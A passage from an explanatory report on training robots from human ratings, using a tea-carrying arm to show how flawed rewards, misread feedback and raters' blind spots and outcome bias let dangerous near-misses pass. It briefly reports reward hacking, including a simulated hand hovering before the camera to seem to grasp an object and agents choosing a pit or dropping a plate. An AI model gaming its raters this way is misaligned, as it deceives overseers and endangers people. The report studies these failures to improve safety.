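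One remedy is to have the task continue after the robot reaches the goal. In a second version of the maze, the software also counted the reward from the robot's next trip, so reaching the water led to more praise. Adding the same amount to every reward then no longer changes which behaviour is best. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 now learned about as well as those that ignored the future, and they adapted better to changes. Of the 19 that had learned the route, 18 could find the water from all ten squares Knox and Stone tested off the usual path. When an obstacle blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way, whereas no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. A tea arm trained this way might cope better when someone moves the chair. But the maze had no hazards at this stage, so the test shows only that knowledge of the goal carried over.

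### Why blame alone fails too

Some of the trainers in the original maze worked around the problem on their own. When the discount factor was 0.99 or 1, most of them gave more blame than praise, and the robots that reached the water had the less positive trainers. One person, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that it responded only to the punishment key.

Constant blame works in that maze because the robot loses points at every step and can stop losing them only by reaching the water, which ends the attempt. If a failure also ends the attempt, the same robot will look for whichever ending is closer. Suppose the trainer gives −1 at every step, the discount factor is 0.99, the water is 19 steps away and a pit is 5 steps away. The discounted total is −17.4 for walking to the water, −100 for wandering forever and −4.9 for jumping into the pit, so the robot will choose the pit.

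The tea arm would face a similar choice if a spill ended the trip. With steady blame of 0.5 per second, the slow path scores −3.4 and the fast one −2.3, but knocking the cup over after one second scores best, at −0.5. Two extra presses of a −1 button at the close pass would make the fast path worse than the slow one, provided the software credited them correctly. It would take four at the spill. So a rater can teach with blame, but they have to blame danger much more than everything else.

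To test the effect of a failure state, Knox and Stone added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. They told people to teach the robot to reach the water as fast as possible and to avoid the pit. Each person could give reward and punishment for up to 450 steps, or six minutes, and the discount factor was always 0.99.

The experiment varied whether the task continued after the robot reached the water or the pit, and how the software planned. In the *episodic* version, reaching either one ended the attempt, and the software counted no later rewards. In the *continuing* version, the robot went back to the start and later rewards still counted. The full planner, VI-TAMER, repeatedly recalculated the long-term value of every square. The local planner, aVI-TAMER, simulated possible routes from the robot's current position, so it mostly updated nearby squares. The local planner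 is less thorough but more realistic, since a real robot arm has far too many possible positions to recalculate the value of each one.

Knox and Stone recruited 20 people for each of the four combinations. After removing incomplete and invalid sessions, they had 15 left for full planning in the continuing version, 16 for full planning in the episodic version, and 14 for local planning in each version. The table shows which group did better on each measure.

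| Comparison | Reached the water ten times | Episodes finished | Steps to first reach the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning: continuing or episodic? | Continuing (p < 0.0001) | Continuing (p = 0.002) | Continuing (p = 0.013) |
| Continuing version: full or local planning? | Full (p = 0.26) | Full (p = 0.057) | Full (p = 0.026) |
| Episodic version: full or local planning? | Local (p = 0.037) | Local (p = 0.062) | Local (p = 0.52) |
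| Local planning: continuing or episodic? | Continuing (p = 0.44) | Continuing (p = 0.58) | Episodic (p = 0.46) |

Full planning in the continuing version did best. With local planning, the continuing and episodic versions did not clearly differ, although Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap between them. In the episodic version, the weaker local planner beat the full planner with the same kind of flawed reward, probably because it was worse at finding the loops that would have kept it from the water.

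Under local planning, praise tends to keep the robot in familiar territory. The software starts by valuing every square at 0, so any square where the robot has received some praise ranks above one it has never visited. A tea arm that received some early praise on the fast path might be slow to find another.

None of the experiment's three measures counts falls into the pit separately, which limits what it can show about physical safety. In the continuing version, a robot that falls loses only its progress and receives whatever blame the trainer adds. If software treated a scald the same way, the arm would learn that the only other consequence of burning someone is having to start again with a new cup.

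### Praise for getting better

MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH on an experiment with a virtual dog. They asked people online to train it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green. An "alright" dog avoided it but took a longer route, and a "good" dog took the shortest route around it. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples of all three behaviours.

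Every dog made three trips, and participants rated each step on a slider that ran from an electric shock (−50) to praise and treats (+50). Each dog behaved according to its type on the first two trips, but every dog took the "alright" route on the third. The ratings for the first step of the third trip therefore show how people judged the same movement by dogs with different histories.

| The dog's first two trips | Mean rating | Median rating |
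|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The habit of praising improvement can teach a robot the wrong lesson about safety. A robot arm that serves tea might start by bumping into people's shoulders. After some practice it misses them by 2 cm, and a pleased rater presses the plus button. The praise is reasonable as encouragement, but software that treats it as a fixed score will record that passing 2 cm from a person is good.

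COACH avoids this by treating praise as relative to the robot's current behavior. Suppose a careful rater values a collision at 0, the 2 cm pass at 4 and the slow path at 10. While the arm nearly always hits people, the 2 cm pass has an advantage of about +4. Its advantage falls to about 0 once such passes are routine, and to about −6 once the arm usually takes the slow path. The rater can therefore consistently praise a movement in the first week and blame it in the third. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy *policy shaping*. COACH can follow it because each press makes the movement more or less likely. Deep TAMER, which keeps retraining on every stored press, would average the old praise with the new blame.

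The reversal still depends on the rater continuing to watch after the collisions have stopped. If the rater loses interest at that point, the arm will have learned to barely miss people.

One of the dog results is more encouraging than the theory behind COACH. Under that theory, an "alright" dog that carried on as before should have received feedback near 0, because its behaviour had neither improved nor got worse. People gave it −18.3. They were apparently comparing its behaviour with what they wanted as well as with its past behaviour, and they knew from the examples that a better route existed. If raters saw the slow tea path before the lesson started, they might keep objecting to the 2 cm pass even after it had become routine.

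But the example the participants had seen also made them punish a safe route for being slow. The maze of green squares had a shorter route that was also safe. With the tea, the shorter route is dangerous, and a rater who doesn't notice the danger would have the same reason to punish the slow route.

A rating scale with more grades for poor behaviour could help raters record improvement without signalling approval. For example, a rater can place a near-miss above a collision without calling the near-miss good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses more of these grades early in training, when most attempts are poor.

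*Pref-GUIDE* corrects for drift in people's standards, which may be another case of people praising improvement. It uses scores that 50 people gave to agents in three games, in sessions of 5 or 10 minutes per game. The same person often gave very different scores to similar moments, especially in the two longer games. *Pref-GUIDE* suggests that people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect results. But the published plots do not show when each score was given, so lapses of attention would also explain the differences.

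*Pref-GUIDE* compares moments close together in time, and it can also train a separate reward model for each person and have the models vote on which moment was better. The voting version did better than the designers' own detailed rewards. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but if everyone rates a near-miss highly because they are relieved that the arm no longer hits people, the vote will favor the near-miss too.

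### What silence means

A rater who presses nothing may be satisfied, bored or undecided, may have missed what happened, or may have stopped praising something the robot has already learned. Sophie's trainers, however, gave more feedback per action as the session went on, apparently because they saw that their feedback was working.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, studied silence with 26 volunteers who judged recorded games of Pac-Man, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time on average. In this study, "policy shaping" means an algorithm, not the training strategy described above. It estimates the probability that an action is good as

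P(good) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

where d is the number of positive judgments minus the number of negative ones, and C is the probability that any one judgment is correct. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7. One positive judgment then gives a probability of 0.7, and silence leaves it at 0.5. The agent combines this estimate with what it learns from the game's own score.

All participants first judged two videos without any instruction about silence. Cederborg and colleagues then told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same videos again, mirrored so that participants would not recognise them. An agent then learned the game with help from each set of judgments.

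| Source of the judgments | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, "silence means no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People, "silence means could do better" | 459 | 410 |

People taught better than the simulated teacher, which recognized only one way to win and marked the others as wrong. The weakest human feedback came from those who thought silence meant approval. Most people would probably treat a robot at home the same way, speaking up only when something goes wrong.

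The agents, however, learned better when the software treated silence as approval, even when the silence came from people who had been told it would count as criticism. Cederborg and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their videos, in which Pac-Man played much better than chance. Labeling every recorded action good, without any human feedback, also worked better than labeling every action bad.

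A robot that often passes too close would not have that advantage. Suppose the tea arm uses this formula and counts each silence as one positive judgment. After ten near-misses without comment, it calculates a 99.98% probability that the turn is good. If the rater then notices and presses minus, the probability falls to 99.95%.

The formula produces such confidence because it assumes that each judgment is independent of the others. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since someone who misjudges a situation once is more likely to misjudge it again. For example, a rater who cannot see the gap between cup and shoulder will miss it on all ten trips.

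### Praise for what comes next

People also use rewards to tell a robot what to do. Thomaz and colleagues let Sophie's trainers attach a reward to a particular object and told them that rewards were feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray sitting on the shelf. No step of the recipe called for leaving it there, so they must have meant that Sophie should pick it up.

With a moving arm, a hint of this kind can teach the opposite of what the rater intended. Suppose the rater remembers the turn from the last trip and presses minus at 1.4 seconds as a warning. The timing would suit a person, but TAMER, with a credit window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, penalizes the movements between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds, when the arm was still going straight along the safe part of the path.

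More precise timing would not make the meaning of feedback clear. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that feedback may concern a particular action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that software should not treat these as interchangeable. A minus for the tea arm could mean "don't turn now", "I wanted it on the other table", "slow down" or "never come this close to me", and a single button gives the person no way to say which. Only the last of these meanings is a safety limit that should still apply tomorrow with a different cup.

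### Correcting for raters who are wrong

Software could try to find and correct raters' mistakes. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) presents a method for this called REPaIR. In one of its examples, a teacher who does not know how far a robot's joints can bend recommends an efficient path through unsafe positions. Such a teacher can be right almost everywhere else, so it makes little sense to trust all their feedback equally.

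REPaIR needs a correct reward function that scores each whole attempt. For every combination of state, action and feedback, it remembers the best total, R, of any attempt in which that combination occurred. It then calculates how far to trust the feedback:

trust in praise = (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

trust in blame = 1 − (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

"Lowest" and "highest" refer to the remembered totals. The software keeps the feedback if trust is above an upper threshold, swaps praise and blame if trust is below a lower threshold, and discards the feedback if trust is between the two.

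In a simulated task of sorting objects into bins, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested six levels of feedback quality, with correct feedback in 0 to 100% of states. They compared REPaIR with three existing methods, each run at about ten fixed levels of trust in the feedback. For one method, REPaIR matched or beat most of the fixed trust levels at all six levels of feedback quality. For the other two, it did so at five of the six. When feedback was perfect, REPaIR sometimes made performance worse.

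A second test of REPaIR used a physical arm that had to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system that lost sight of the cup when the arm was in the way. Average performance was higher with REPaIR, but with five runs per method, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Neither test used feedback from people.

For safety, the method is only as good as its reward function. Suppose the designers of the tea arm give 100 for delivery and subtract 1 for each second, much like the reward in the cup task. The fast path earns 95, the highest total so far. A careful rater sees the turn and presses minus. The trust in that blame is 1 − 1 = 0, so REPaIR reverses it into praise. If the reward function included clearance, the same calculation would keep the careful rater's feedback and correct the careless rater's. But then the designers would already have written down the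 safety rule they hoped to learn from people.

Even raters who make no obvious mistakes can differ greatly as teachers. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together under certain rules. Correct answers averaged 9.87 and wrong ones 4.20, but people gave partial credit for different things. Nine considered only how many of the right cards the robot had picked, seven only how closely its cards followed the rules, and twenty considered both.

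Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores, used it to label ten million simulated boards, and trained a separate neural network for each person on those labels. The networks' accuracy on new boards ranged from 3.2% to 100%. Familiarity with machine learning or with the game made no significant difference. The formulas only approximate what people would have said, and Set is very different from carrying tea, but people could easily differ in a similar way when scoring a robot that carries tea. One rater might score a clumsy trip by how close the cup got to the table, and another by how much room the arm gave the person. Both are sensible ways to score, but the robot would learn to keep its distance from people only from the second.

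A rater may also not realise that the lesson has failed. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) analysed 20 papers on teaching robots, including some in which the robot was not learning at all. Teachers judged the robot's progress from its visible behaviour, and scripted movements and glances were enough to make them exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing to help it. If the tea arm pauses after every minus, the person in the chair may conclude that it has learned to keep away, so it would be wise to test it with empty cups first.

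## What a watching person can and cannot see of physical danger

Even a rater who understands the software and gives honest, well-timed feedback can judge only what they see. If a dangerous movement looks the same as a safe one, they will give both the same score, and so will everyone else who watches the same video.

### When two trips look alike

Suppose a family films from the side as the robot arm carries the tea, with the camera 3 metres from the person in the chair. The cup passes between the camera and the person's shoulder, so the gap between cup and shoulder lies along the camera's line of sight. The gap is 2 cm on the fast path and 30 cm on the slow one, but in both videos the cup passes in front of the shoulder.

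The most direct clue is size, because a cup nearer the camera looks larger. If the video is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a cup 8 cm across is about 45 pixels wide on the fast path and 49 on the slow one. A rater would have to spot that difference and know what it meant. A camera 3 metres overhead would make this easy, since the extra 28 cm of clearance would span about 155 pixels.

More raters don't help with the side view. A rating can be written as

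rating = g(what the rater sees) + personal error

where g stands for the judgement that people on average make of that view. Averaging over 100 raters cuts the random error to a tenth. But if two rollouts look the same, g is the same for both, and the averages converge on the same number. If the raters compare the two directly, they can only guess, and the votes split evenly.

The tea videos differ in length, which makes matters worse because raters who can't see the gap will probably choose based on speed. If 70% of people prefer the quicker delivery, a majority of five raters will choose the fast path 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters will choose it almost every time.

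Giving the reward model better sensors than the raters have won't make up for what the raters can't see. Even if the model receives the exact clearance, it may learn that people like small clearances if raters choose quicker paths and those paths usually pass closer to obstacles. A robot can also exploit a camera's blind spot, as a simulated hand at OpenAI did when it hovered between the camera and an object and appeared to grasp it.

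### Which hazards show

| Hazard | What a rater sees | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, spill or drop | The event, if it happens in view | Cameras, contact sensors |
| Small clearance | The gap, from some angles | Depth camera or motion tracking |
| Short time-to-collision | The gap and the speed, both roughly | Distance tracked over time |
| High contact force or pressure | The touch, but not how hard it is | Force and pressure sensors |
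| Weak grip | Nothing until the object slips | Grip force and friction |
| Internal damage | Nothing until something fails | Inspection, or a record of past loads |
| Long braking distance | Nothing until the robot has to stop | A braking test |

Some hazards, such as a weak grip, are invisible to a person watching. A full 400-gram cup weighs about 3.9 newtons. If two fingers hold it by friction alone, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. Grips of 5 and 15 newtons look identical on video, but a slight upward jerk is enough to make the cup slip from the weaker one.

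A rater who has only watched an arm complete its trips also cannot tell its braking distance, which equals the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. An arm that approaches someone at 40 cm per second needs 2 cm to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and 8 cm if it brakes at 1. The harder stop would tilt the surface of a cup of tea by about 22 degrees, so an arm carrying a full cup may have to brake gently.

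Even the visible events in the first row are an imperfect guide to harm. *Tangles* (Benford, Garrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of road incidents involving horses in which 44.5% of the injuries came from incidents where nothing hit the horse. Similarly, someone who jerks away from a hot cup can get hurt without the cup touching them.

### Why video cannot show a safe level of force

Benford and colleagues argue that as robots spread into homes, people will collide with them, and the question is how. Some small robots, such as robot cleaners, already use gentle bumps to find their way around. The definition of physical safety they quote from an earlier survey rules out unwanted contact but allows necessary or unavoidable contact if the forces stay below the thresholds for discomfort or injury. When a robot routinely touches people, a rater can see that contact happened but not whether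 it was too hard.

Industrial standards set numerical limits. For some years, the limits for robots that share a workspace with people were in ISO/TS 15066, the specification from which *SafeVLA-Bench*, a benchmark, took its 200-newton ceiling. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated that specification. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, says the second part of the revised standard now contains its own force and pressure limits.

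Both limits depend on whether the body part can move away. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps it against something. In *transient* contact, the robot pushes it and it is free to move. The 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066 allowed up to 140 newtons on a clamped hand or chest and 65 newtons on a clamped face. It allowed twice as much force in transient contact with the hand or chest, but set no higher limit for the face. Anyone certifying an industrial robot must now use the 2025 edition's values.

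The force limit usually matters most when the contact area is large, as with a padded arm, and the pressure limit when the robot or its tool has a sharp edge. A push of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through an edge of half a square centimetre produces 200. A rater may notice a sharp edge but cannot see how much force it applies.

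A simple model shows how much the video leaves out. If the body gives way like a spring and the person does not move back, the peak force is

peak force = speed × √(effective mass × stiffness)

The effective mass is the part of the robot's mass that acts at the point of contact, including the inertia of its motors and gears. Suppose two arms that look alike each bump into someone's chest at 80 cm per second, and the chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. With an effective mass of 2 kg, the peak force is about 180 newtons. With 8 kg it is about 360 newtons, well over the 280 newtons that the 2016 specification allowed for a transient contact with the chest. A person watching videos of the two collisions could not tell from the arms' appearance or speed which one hit harder.

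A rater watching the tea arm on a screen cannot measure force, so testers use instruments. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023), a specification for testing contact between people and robots, covers the types and locations of contact, the design and calibration of the measuring device, and the force and pressure sensors inside it.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

A dispute over a humanoid robot depends partly on such measurements. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian company Figure AI, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company fired him abruptly, days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

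According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), the complaint alleges that the company's Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges the forces were more than double what it takes to break an adult skull. A person watching footage of the robot watering a house plant could not tell whether either claim is true.

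Other alleged dangers were visible to anyone present. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. Kalil reports that the punch left a gash a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch. A robot also allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. A bystander could have recognised that as a near miss, but would have needed a force measurement to tell whether the kick would have caused a bruise or a fracture.

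The complaint also alleges that the robots could not reliably sense people nearby, and that managers blocked some safety measures because they would have made the robot look less impressive to investors. If that is true, people were already favoring the robot's appearance over its safety well before any non-expert rated it.

A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called the allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court. In December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that none of the claims had been tested at trial.

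### Whether training helps people see danger

A more skilled observer might judge clearance and time-to-collision better, because both are partly visible, but no one can be trained to see force.

People do have a useful visual cue for an approaching object, because its image grows. The time left until it arrives is roughly

time-to-collision = apparent size / growth in apparent size per second

This works with a cup of any size, but only for the person it is approaching. In the side camera's view, the cup's image shrinks slightly as it moves towards the shoulder, and the viewer can't tell directly from the rate of shrinking when the cup will get there.

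Even people who have this cue don't rely on it alone. In *Pictorial and Motion-Based Information for Depth Perception* (1991), DeLucia showed people computer displays of approaching objects. Viewers could judge that a large, distant object would hit them before a small, near one, even when the small one would arrive first. A rater might similarly worry about a bulky arm in the background and overlook a small cup in front of it.

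Research on driving is more encouraging about training. In a hazard perception test, people watch traffic filmed from the driver's seat and respond as soon as they notice a potential danger. Wallis and Horswill (2007) examined why experienced drivers and trained novices respond faster than untrained novices. Their analysis suggested that untrained novices were slower mainly because they needed a situation to look more dangerous before they would call it a hazard. If robot raters are similar, a short lesson with examples of close passes might get them to press the minus button sooner, provided the camera shows the gap.

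Expertise helps less than one might expect in grading danger. Road safety researchers train observers to use estimates of speed and distance to record *traffic conflicts*, or near-misses between road users. Yet a 1992 paper by Kruysse and Wijlhuizen is titled *Why Are Experts Not Better in Judging the Danger of Filmed Traffic Conflicts?* Training can give observers a shared definition of a conflict without improving their eyesight, and a film may not contain the information they need.

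In *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills*, Chen, White and colleagues (2014) asked online workers and expert surgeons to score the same recording of robot-assisted suturing. The crowd's average score was very close to the surgeons'. This suggests that many untrained raters can together match a few expensive experts, at least in judging how skilfully someone handles instruments.

An untrained viewer can recognise steady hands, but a surgeon with steady hands can still cut the wrong duct. To avoid cutting the bile duct by mistake when removing a gallbladder, the surgeon should reach the *critical view of safety* before cutting anything. This means clearing away the tissue that hides the anatomy, separating the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and seeing that only two structures enter the gallbladder. A viewer needs to know some anatomy to tell whether the surgeon has reached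 this view.

Raters could make a similar mistake with the tea arm. Both of its paths may look smooth and steady, and a crowd that is good at scoring smoothness could agree on high marks for both. Untrained raters may be good at spotting clumsiness but still miss dangers that take a measurement or specialist knowledge to detect.

### Watching on video and in the room

Unlike someone watching a recording, a person in the room can move their head, listen to the motors and use both eyes. Suppose a rater sits where the side camera stood, 3 metres from the chair, with eyes about 6 cm apart. A 30 cm gap between cup and shoulder produces a difference of about 8 minutes of arc between the two eyes' views, while a 2 cm gap produces only half a minute. People with good depth vision can detect differences of less than one minute, so this rater should be able to tell the two paths apart, even though they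 are barely distinguishable in the camera's recording.

That calculation holds only if the rater is looking at the right place during the fraction of a second when the cup is closest. Someone looking at the tabletop or their phone will miss it. A recording lets the rater replay the moment or slow it down. Adding an overhead camera also costs less than hiring a rater with exceptional eyesight.

When people judge comfort, it may matter less whether they watch live or on video. Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Methodological Issues in HRI*, compared live and filmed trials of a robot approaching a person, and people's preferences about the direction of approach largely agreed. A viewer can tell from a video that a robot is coming from behind, but seeing how many centimetres away it stopped is much harder. The result therefore supports trusting filmed ratings of approach direction but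 offers little evidence about clearance.

The person in the chair is best placed to notice the cup coming if they are looking at it, but they may be reading or have poor eyesight. If a family picks someone else as the rater, it would make sense to seat that person where they can see the gap from the side, at right angles to the camera in the example.

### Making hidden damage visible

Software could display dangers that people can't see. This is easier in a simulator, which already calculates the forces. In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues built a system that uses those forces to calculate damage and shows it to people while they control a simulated robot.

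Every part of every tracked object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses health as it suffers damage. An object is only as healthy as its worst part. For mechanical damage, the software splits the contact forces into those aligned with the object's change of motion, as in a drop or a knock, and the rest, as in squeezing. It then calculates

load = α × (forces aligned with the change of motion) + β × (other forces)

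damage = Λ × (load − threshold), if the load exceeds the threshold

The weights α and β reflect what the object is sensitive to. A paper cup, for instance, tolerates a fall better than a squeeze. Λ sets how quickly damage builds up. If a load of 60 acts on an object with a threshold of 20 and a Λ of 0.5, the object loses 20 points of health in one time step. Similar rules subtract health for temperatures outside a safe range and for contact with too much liquid.

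The benchmark has 32 tasks across two simulators, based on 21 designs. Most tasks have a tempting shortcut that reaches the goal but risks damage, and a safer way that takes more care.

To test the display, Balaji and colleagues had people demonstrate five tasks by remote control, such as picking up an egg and pouring water near a laptop. For half the demonstrations, the operators saw only the normal video. For the other half, they also saw a health bar for each tracked object, and the software could tint damaged objects red. The bars keep working when an object leaves the picture, such as when a wine bottle falls behind the furniture. The appendix lists 30 to 45 demonstrations per task in each condition.

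The researchers then trained policies to imitate the demonstrations, and counted a rollout as safe if it completed the task and every object's health stayed above 95. The clearest example of hidden danger is wiping a counter, where the expected damage is to the robot from pressing too hard. A policy trained on all the demonstrations completed this task every time, but safely in only 35% of rollouts. A rater who judged only by the clean counter would have rated every rollout a success.

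Policies that learned only from demonstrations made with the health display were substantially safer. So were policies trained after the software removed either the damaging parts of the data or every demonstration in which any object's health dropped below 95. People who could see the damage avoided a good deal of it. But the display and the final test used the same formulas, so the result depends on how well those formulas represent real damage. The operators also gave demonstrations rather than ratings, and the paper doesn't report whether they had any training in robotics.

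The same damage score can go straight into the reward, with no person watching:

reward = task reward − w × damage

A robot rewarded only for putting a plate on a counter learned to drop it, because that was the quickest way to get it closer to the target. Almost none of its attempts succeeded safely. When the reward also penalized damage, over 80% did. Further training with the penalty raised the rate of safe success from 20% to 100% for a policy that moved a glass of water, but only from 13% to 33% for one that put a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects.

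Balaji and colleagues also tested Nvidia's GR00T, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, without training it further on their tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
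| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera | 8% | 4% |

In the microwave task, the anticipated damage comes from pressing too hard on the appliance, but a person watching would mostly see a robot successfully switching it on. The exact percentages depend on thresholds that people set by hand for each object. Even so, the gaps are large, and almost every success at opening the microwave door involved damage.

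### What the display leaves out

In the final test, a real robot arm shelved a cereal box and poured water. One policy had learned from demonstrations made without the health display, and the other from the full set of demonstrations after the software removed the damaging ones.

| Real-robot result | Trained without damage information | Trained on filtered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 70% | 75% |
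| Completed it safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell by 60 percentage points, a big enough difference to take seriously even with only 20 trials per policy. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing people the health bars, because the second policy benefited from automatic filtering and a different set of demonstrations.

The real robot also had no health bars, so Balaji and colleagues had to judge safety by what they could observe, such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop. An arm that had strained a joint without breaking anything could still have been judged safe. To give a lay rater at home the kind of information the operators had in simulation, a manufacturer would need to measure it with sensors or estimate it from the robot's motors.

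Displaying damage would not be enough for the tea arm, even with perfect sensors. On the fast path, the cup touches nobody and no tea spills, so every health bar would stay at 100. A rater who trusted the display might become more confident about the 2 cm pass. The benchmark's tasks also track damage only to objects and robots, not people.

A useful display for near-misses would have to show how close the cup came to the person. It could draw a line from the cup to the nearest part of the person, label it with the distance, and freeze the video at the closest point. The rater could then distinguish two trips that look alike from the side, because one would be labeled "2 cm" and the other "30 cm".

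## Whether people mark down a near-miss that ended well

A display that labels the gap "2 cm" helps the rater see the close pass, but the rater still has to give a low mark to a trip that delivered the tea quickly and hurt nobody. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1980s and have mostly found that people excuse a risky decision when it ends well.

### Judging a decision by how it ended

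Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short descriptions of medical decisions. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew about the 8% risk in both versions.

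Over seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. This difference is called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Someone watching the tea arm doesn't know the odds of a scald, so it can be reasonable for them to learn from the outcome, but one clean delivery is very weak evidence. Suppose the arm scalds someone on one trip in 50 along a dangerous path and one in 5,000 along a safe path. A rater who initially thinks a path is equally likely to be either kind should lower the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to 49.5% after one clean delivery, and to about 45% after ten. The rater should give far more weight to a visible gap of 2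 cm.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could copy an earlier answer, as some of the students had done. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had.

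Unlike the students, most of these people thought the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and even they rated the successful decision higher (1.71 against 0.96). A developer therefore can't rely on lay raters to treat a near-miss as a failure, as an engineer would.

Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither experiment included a version without an ending, so the bias might come from success raising ratings, death lowering them, or both. This matters for the tea arm because nearly all its close passes end well. If bad endings lower ratings but good endings don't raise them, people who saw the tea arrive would rate the fast path no higher than if they hadn't seen it arrive.

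Professional experience does not seem to remove outcome bias. Dolan (2024) reports in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* that outcomes also swayed pilots' judgments of decisions in simulated flights.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests that people making preference comparisons may undervalue caution when the risky option turns out well. Forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man took a certain $100 instead of an even chance of $200. His choice averaged 18.1 when the gamble would have lost, but only 12.4 when it would have won. A rater who compares the two tea videos also sees the risky option turn out well, because the fast path saves three seconds.

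### "It held" and "it almost failed"

In one version of the bypass case, the bad outcome happened. Near-miss research examines how people judge a decision when only luck prevented harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near-miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

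Dillon and Tinsley then found that people who knew about a near-miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, a rater could correctly say that passing 2 cm from someone with hot tea is dangerous and still feel comfortable pressing plus.

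The same research group found this pattern with natural hazards. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near-miss with a flood or hurricane.

But near-misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who focus on the escape associate the hazard with coping well and relax, while those who focus on how close the harm came feel exposed and take precautions. An article on PreventionWeb calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near-misses, respectively. Signs of the harm that could have happened push people towards the "vulnerable" interpretation.

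If a robot arm carries a cup close past a person's shoulder without spilling, a rater can easily conclude that the arm was in control. A few drops on the armrest would make the same pass look like a near-miss. If the arm learned to spill less but still passed just as close, raters would lose the cue that might have led them to mark it down.

People who recognise a narrow escape may also keep quiet about it. Patient Safety Learning's *Resilience vs vulnerability* (2021) summarises a study of near-miss reporting in radiation oncology. The closer an event had come to causing harm, the more staff's reporting depended on whether they felt safe to speak up. A care worker rating a robot that their employer has just bought might be most reluctant to mark down the passes that came closest to hurting someone.

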